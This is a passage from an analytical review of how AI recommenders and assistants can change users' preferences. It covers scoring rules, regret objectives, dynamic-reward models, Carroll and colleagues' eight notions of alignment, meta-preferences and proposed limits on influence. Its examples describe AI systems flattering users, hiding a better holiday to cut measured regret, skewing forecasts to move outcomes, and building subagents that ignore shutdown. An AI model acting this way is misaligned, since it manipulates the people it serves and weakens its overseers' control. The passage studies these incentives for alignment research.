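Chen and colleagues' lottery divides each score by the probability of the action taken. This probability is known when a recommender picks one article at random, but not when it shows a list and lets the user pick, because the probability then depends on the preferences the recommender is meant to learn.

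The lottery also has to give even the worst action some chance. A company with 100,000 users that gave each way of talking to them at least a 1 per cent chance would use the worst one on about 1,000 people. If that changed what they wanted, the company couldn't undo the change and try something else. It could compare groups of users, but it would get an average that might fit no individual user. Smaller probabilities would expose fewer people to the worst action but make the scores noisier.

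Irreversible actions are also a problem for objectives based on regret. A cautious designer might tell the system to keep its regret low under every preference the person could have. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that this is often impossible if the system has to make an irreversible decision early, even when the person can later explain exactly what they want.

### Forecasts that people choose by

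Boeken and colleagues require that a forecast influence the outcome only through the listed action. A conditional forecast of enjoyment can easily break this condition. If telling people they will probably like a film makes them like it more, the forecast affects their enjoyment even after they have decided to watch.

The forecaster then has a reason to misreport even though the forecast is conditional on watching. Hiding the forecast from viewers would solve this, but then they couldn't use it.

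When people choose for themselves, their taste is also a hidden common cause, because it affects both what they pick and how much they enjoy it. Suppose a website publishes the chance that people who watch a horror film will enjoy it. Half the public are horror fans, who always watch and have a 90 per cent chance of enjoying it. The other half have a 10 per cent chance of enjoying it and watch only if the forecast is above 60 per cent. If the forecast is 60 per cent or lower, only the fans watch, and 90 per cent of viewers enjoy the film. If the forecast is higher, everybody watches, and only 50 per cent enjoy it. No forecast is therefore correct, even though each is conditional on watching.

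The website could publish separate, correct forecasts for fans and for everyone else, but only if it already knew who the fans were. Assigning films at random would break the link between taste and choice, so a conditional forecast of enjoyment seems to need random assignment.

### More than two options

Oesterheld and colleagues' exponential rule keeps a forecast as accurate as the designer wants, but only for yes-or-no questions. People usually choose among more than two options. A designer might try to handle this by splitting a preference into pairs, asking whether the person prefers tea to coffee, then coffee to juice, and so on.

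The exponential rule can distort reports much more than the Brier score does if one forecaster answers all the questions. Suppose the first answer has a true probability of 0.5 whatever the forecaster reports. The second has a probability of 0.8 + 0.01(0.5 − p₁), where p₁ is the report on the first question, so even the most extreme first report changes this probability by only half a percentage point. The forecaster does best by reporting 0.497 on the first question under the Brier score, but 0 under the exponential rule with K = 25.

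This happens because the rule penalizes an error near 0.8 about 1,800 times as much as the same error near 0.5, and the rewards for moving the target are just as uneven. The forecaster therefore makes its first answer very inaccurate to raise the second probability slightly. The symmetric version of the rule is less extreme but still leads to an error of about 0.09 on the first question.

Giving each question to a separate forecaster would help, because each would then be scored on only one answer and the two-outcome guarantee would apply again. This would work only if the forecasters did not collude.

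### Scoring a preference that nobody observes

Anyone can check whether it rained, but a person's preferences can only be inferred from what they say or do, and an assistant can influence both. Carroll and colleagues could not draw definite conclusions about preferences from their records of users' choices without the formula they assume for how preferences lead to choices.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* lists reasons to distrust both what people say they prefer and what their behaviour suggests. People may not report their preferences accurately, the wording of a question can affect their answers, and they don't always act rationally. Behaviour and preferences also affect each other. If a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether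 it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

A scoring construction might still remove the reward for changing what people report. If an accurate forecast earns the same score whether a user says yes 50 or 90 per cent of the time, the assistant gains nothing from flattering the user or changing their mind. But the score then rewards accuracy about reports, which may differ from the user's real preferences. Suppose a user would say yes half the time based on their real preference, but says yes 90 per cent of the time because of flattery. A forecast of 0.9 gets no penalty under the estimated divergence, while a forecast of 0.5, which describes the real preference, gets a penalty of 0.16. Collecting a second report doesn't correct this, because the same flattery affects both.

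A further problem with regret is that nobody observes the best result that was possible. Suppose an assistant books a holiday worth 9 to a traveller who could have had one worth 10. If the traveller knows about the better holiday, the measured regret is 1. If the assistant never mentions it, the traveller may believe that 9 was the best available, and the measured regret is zero. Unlike the ordinary reward, an objective based on regret therefore gives the assistant a reason to hide the better holiday after the booking.

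Inferring people's preferences from what they do depends on how well they choose. Someone who watches game shows every night may enjoy them, or may dislike them and watch out of habit. Both explanations predict the same viewing, so a proper scoring rule gives those predictions the same score. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

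It also defines overriding a person's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their usual way of acting leads to high regret. Autoplay would override the preferences of the habitual viewer, but not those of the one who enjoys game shows. The definition has no natural zero, because an AI that merely fails to help a person become perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. To penalise an assistant for overriding preferences, a designer would therefore first have to assume what the viewer wants and how much help the viewer is owed.

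## Is removing the reward for influence enough?

Suppose a designer overcame the remaining difficulties and built an assistant that gains nothing by changing its user's preferences but has a reason to learn them. The assistant could still change what the user wants, or do nothing while another system changes it. It might also be worse at its job, because people often want to change.

### Influence without a reward for it

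An action can change what people want even if an agent chose it for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of an objective that rewards an agent only for behaving as randomly as possible. The reward has nothing to do with people, but if random behaviour changes their preferences, the best agent will change them. They therefore say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever all its best policies make preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. This definition includes side effects, so it is broader than the control incentive in causal influence diagrams, which leaves them out.

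Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed path-specific objectives, compare the problem to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type a command in full before it erases their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A path-specific objective removes the agent's motive to do damage but doesn't prevent accidents. One example of ordinary behaviour doing harm is enough to show that a person's preferences are vulnerable to accidents, but proving that they aren't vulnerable is, they say, an open problem.

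A correction can cancel one reward for influence and leave another in place. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) studies an agent that makes cars and has a button for its operators to press. A correction term makes the agent indifferent to the button, but it doesn't cancel any separate reason the agent's ordinary reward gives it to press or disable the button.

The same could happen with a writing assistant. Suppose its designers make sure it can't get better ratings by changing a user's taste, but also penalize it for using computing time. Short drafts take less computing time, so the assistant gains by teaching users to like them. The car-making agent's designers can discourage it from touching the button by making that use up resources it needs for cars. Taste is harder to protect this way, because the assistant influences it through drafts it has to write anyway.

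An indifferent assistant has no reason to stop others from influencing people, just as the recommender had no reason to switch off autoplay. *Human Control* (2023) points out that agents designed to be indifferent to shutdown may even build subagents that ignore a shutdown instruction. Similarly, an assistant indifferent to its user's taste might hand a task to a recommendation service that earns money from clicks, without checking what the service does to the user. The designer could reward the assistant for protecting the user's preferences, but the assistant would gain by keeping the user away from teachers, friends and good arguments.

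### Changes that people want

Carroll and colleagues note that changing the person may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that avoided changing his taste would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose.

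Deciding which changes count as wanted is harder. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but then asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

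### When the reward function can change

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states s, actions a, a rule for how actions lead to new states, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the world and the person:

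T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), so we can ask how a person in one state would judge something that happens to them in another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. At each step, an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or leave her alone, which makes her tired. When tired, Diana assigns a value of 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she applies these values even to times when she is tired.

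Suppose Diana starts tired and there are three steps. If the trainer never nudges her, she stays tired and experiences a total reward of 30. If it always nudges her, she experiences −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. But tired Diana would value the three nudges at −300, and energised Diana would value them at 300.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts. The table applies each to Diana's three steps.

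| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Never nudge | Always nudge | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana as she is at each step | 30 | 100 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Diana as she is at the end | 30 | 300 | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Diana as she is at the start | 30 | −300 | Can lock in preferences or leave people unhappy |
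| Natural shifts reward | Diana as she would have been without the trainer | 30 | −300 | Gives up on improving that development, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana at each step, if her development stays natural | 30 | Not allowed | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Diana now, about the next step only | 10 | −100 | Plans badly, and still rewards influence that works at once |
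| Privileged reward | One chosen Diana, here the energised one | −300 | 300 | Someone has to choose which one |
| ParetoUD | Every Diana she could become | Allowed | Not allowed | One objection can rule out a policy |

The real-time notion can even favour something that every version of a person rejects. Suppose a person values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and influencing them once changes these values to 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone both before and after the change. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

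Carroll and colleagues see ordinary RLHF as similar to the final notion, because people rate an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. If each reply counts as a separate step, RLHF is also similar to the myopic notion.

The natural and myopic notions both fail in an example about clickbait. A user enjoys clickbait more than news at first, but seeing it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A myopic recommender serves the clickbait because it ignores the later disillusionment. Under the natural notion, the recommender keeps serving clickbait because it uses the judgement the user would have had if they had only seen news and never become disillusioned.

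A recommender can also be less myopic than it looks. Suppose it always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction includes the effects of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges to the best long-term policy.

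ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction. Among these policies, it picks one where no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst result, so the system may encourage either career. But tired Diana's objection is enough to stop the trainer from ever nudging her.

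### A survey of cases, with one more general argument

Carroll and colleagues use examples to show that each of the eight notions either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious, which leaves open whether a ninth would succeed. Their verdicts also depend on moral judgements that they say readers may dispute. For example, they consider leaving Diana alone more or less acceptable, but find it hard to assess whether nudging her is acceptable.

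They prove a theorem about the real-time notion for cases where a person can change only once, permanently, and the results of the system's actions are certain. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, every optimal policy will bring about the change when the horizon is long enough.

Their broadest argument comes from comparing Diana with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Replacing the nudge with a conspiracy theory and energised Diana with the converted Bob leaves all the numbers the same, so any formula based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike. If it is right to nudge Diana but wrong to convert Bob, no such formula gives the right answer for both.

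A designer could avoid this by including more information, such as whether the influence involves deception. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on leaving such facts out, but doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice. The argument therefore rules out only formulas that don't account for how a preference changed.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements change over time. An AI system should follow someone's later answers if they reflect better-formed preferences, but it may be better to ignore the change if the person has just stopped considering all the information. So a developer has to know why the answers changed.

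### Preferences as they would have developed anyway

One possible standard is how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Path-specific objectives and shift penalties can both use this as a baseline. This baseline allows people to change their minds without giving the system credit for changes it causes.

The most serious objection is that there may be no neutral baseline for measuring how much a system influences its target. A music service has to show its users something, so its designers might take random songs or popular ones as the default. Suppose a user's chance of choosing jazz would become 0.7 with random songs and 0.5 with popular ones. A recommender that brings it to 0.6 has lowered it by 0.1 relative to random songs but raised it by 0.1 relative to popular ones.

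Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that no system that structures people's choices is neutral, and that even asking people what they prefer helps form their preferences. Carroll and colleagues had to choose what to count as inaction in the clickbait example. They chose showing news, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues reply that a baseline is still useful for analysing influence, and that designers should be especially cautious where they can't define one. Their reply is a good reason to measure departures from a baseline, but it doesn't show that the baseline is better for the person. Someone becoming addicted to gambling, for example, might keep getting worse without the system.

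### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose judging changes in preferences by people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these concerns "preference-change preferences". For example, someone might be happy to learn to like exercise through practice but object to subliminal messages that had the same effect.

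Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content.

They acknowledge that the recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then get consent. The meta-preferences would become the new target, and a system rewarded for satisfying them could gain by making them easier to satisfy. Their best defence is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. This everyday stability is weak evidence that meta-preferences would stay stable when a system gains by changing them and can keep trying.

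Carroll and colleagues describe another defence, from the economist David George. On his view, we can still judge whether a change in someone's preferences was good for them, even if their meta-preferences changed too, as long as the two didn't change together. Alice's probably would change together, because the assistant, by soothing her worries about her health, makes her want fast food and also stop minding that she wants it.

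It is also unclear how much weight meta-preferences should have. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also deny that a person's true preferences are always those they would have after calm, informed reflection. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments, so choosing calm reflection as the standard already relies on a meta-preference.

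### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people who choose for themselves. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that decisions that change who we are have no rational basis, because the person who decides and the person who lives with the result judge it by different standards. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2019 that we can take a weighted average of the judgements of our different selves.

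In Diana's case, nudging her scores higher on this average if energised Diana has more than about 35 per cent of the weight. With the same weights, converting Bob would also score higher, since the numbers are the same. The choice of weights could also bring back the reward for influence. If each self were weighted by how long it existed, always nudging Diana would score 100 and never nudging her 30, as under the real-time notion. Carroll and colleagues add that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

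Paul and Cass Sunstein later proposed that an outsider may legitimately nudge people's choices if the nudge leaves them better off, as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could also produce this approval, and suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Diana and Bob would both pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions and to every self that the system could bring about.

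Pettigrew's test protects better against manipulation, but it rules out help that someone refuses now and would be grateful for later. A person could partly solve this by agreeing, while energised, to be nudged later when tired. Alice's first instruction was such an agreement, and the hard question was whether she could cancel it.

### Limits on how a system may shape people

Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences to be unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

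- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences may move.
- Epistemic integrity means that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences must not grow on average.
- Empowerment means that the system keeps more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

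For bounded influence, they compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. Let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The total influence must stay within a budget B:

Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

A second limit applies to the distance at each step. Unlike indifference, these limits would cover side effects, because they depend on what happens to the person rather than on why the system acted. They would also cover influence through a service that the assistant chose to use, if the designer's model included it. They would give the assistant no reason to prevent influence that would also happen under the baseline.

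The formula compares average preferences, so it can miss influence that averages out. Suppose a user's chance of choosing X would be 0.5 under the baseline, but the system is equally likely to push it to 0.1 or 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

Reflective endorsement is open to Pettigrew's objection, because a system could manipulate someone into approving of what it had done. The limits on influence and factual error are meant to restrict this, but they can do so only if the designer can estimate preferences and beliefs that nobody observes directly. Kanwal and Tran sketch the idea but provide no algorithm or experiment.

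They also criticise ParetoUD as too cautious because inaction always passes its first test. This criticism is only partly fair, since ParetoUD rejects inaction when another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. But Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases may be rare.

The main objection to Kanwal and Tran's proposal is that someone has to choose the baseline, the budget and the other limits. They accept this but argue that designers already make such choices without stating them, and that stating them is better. They also give up the idea of a single neutral baseline. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's.

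The choice of baseline can reverse what counts as too much influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. Under that baseline, helping a gambler lose interest in betting would use up the budget, whereas if the baseline were a good addiction counsellor, leaving the gambler alone would use it up.
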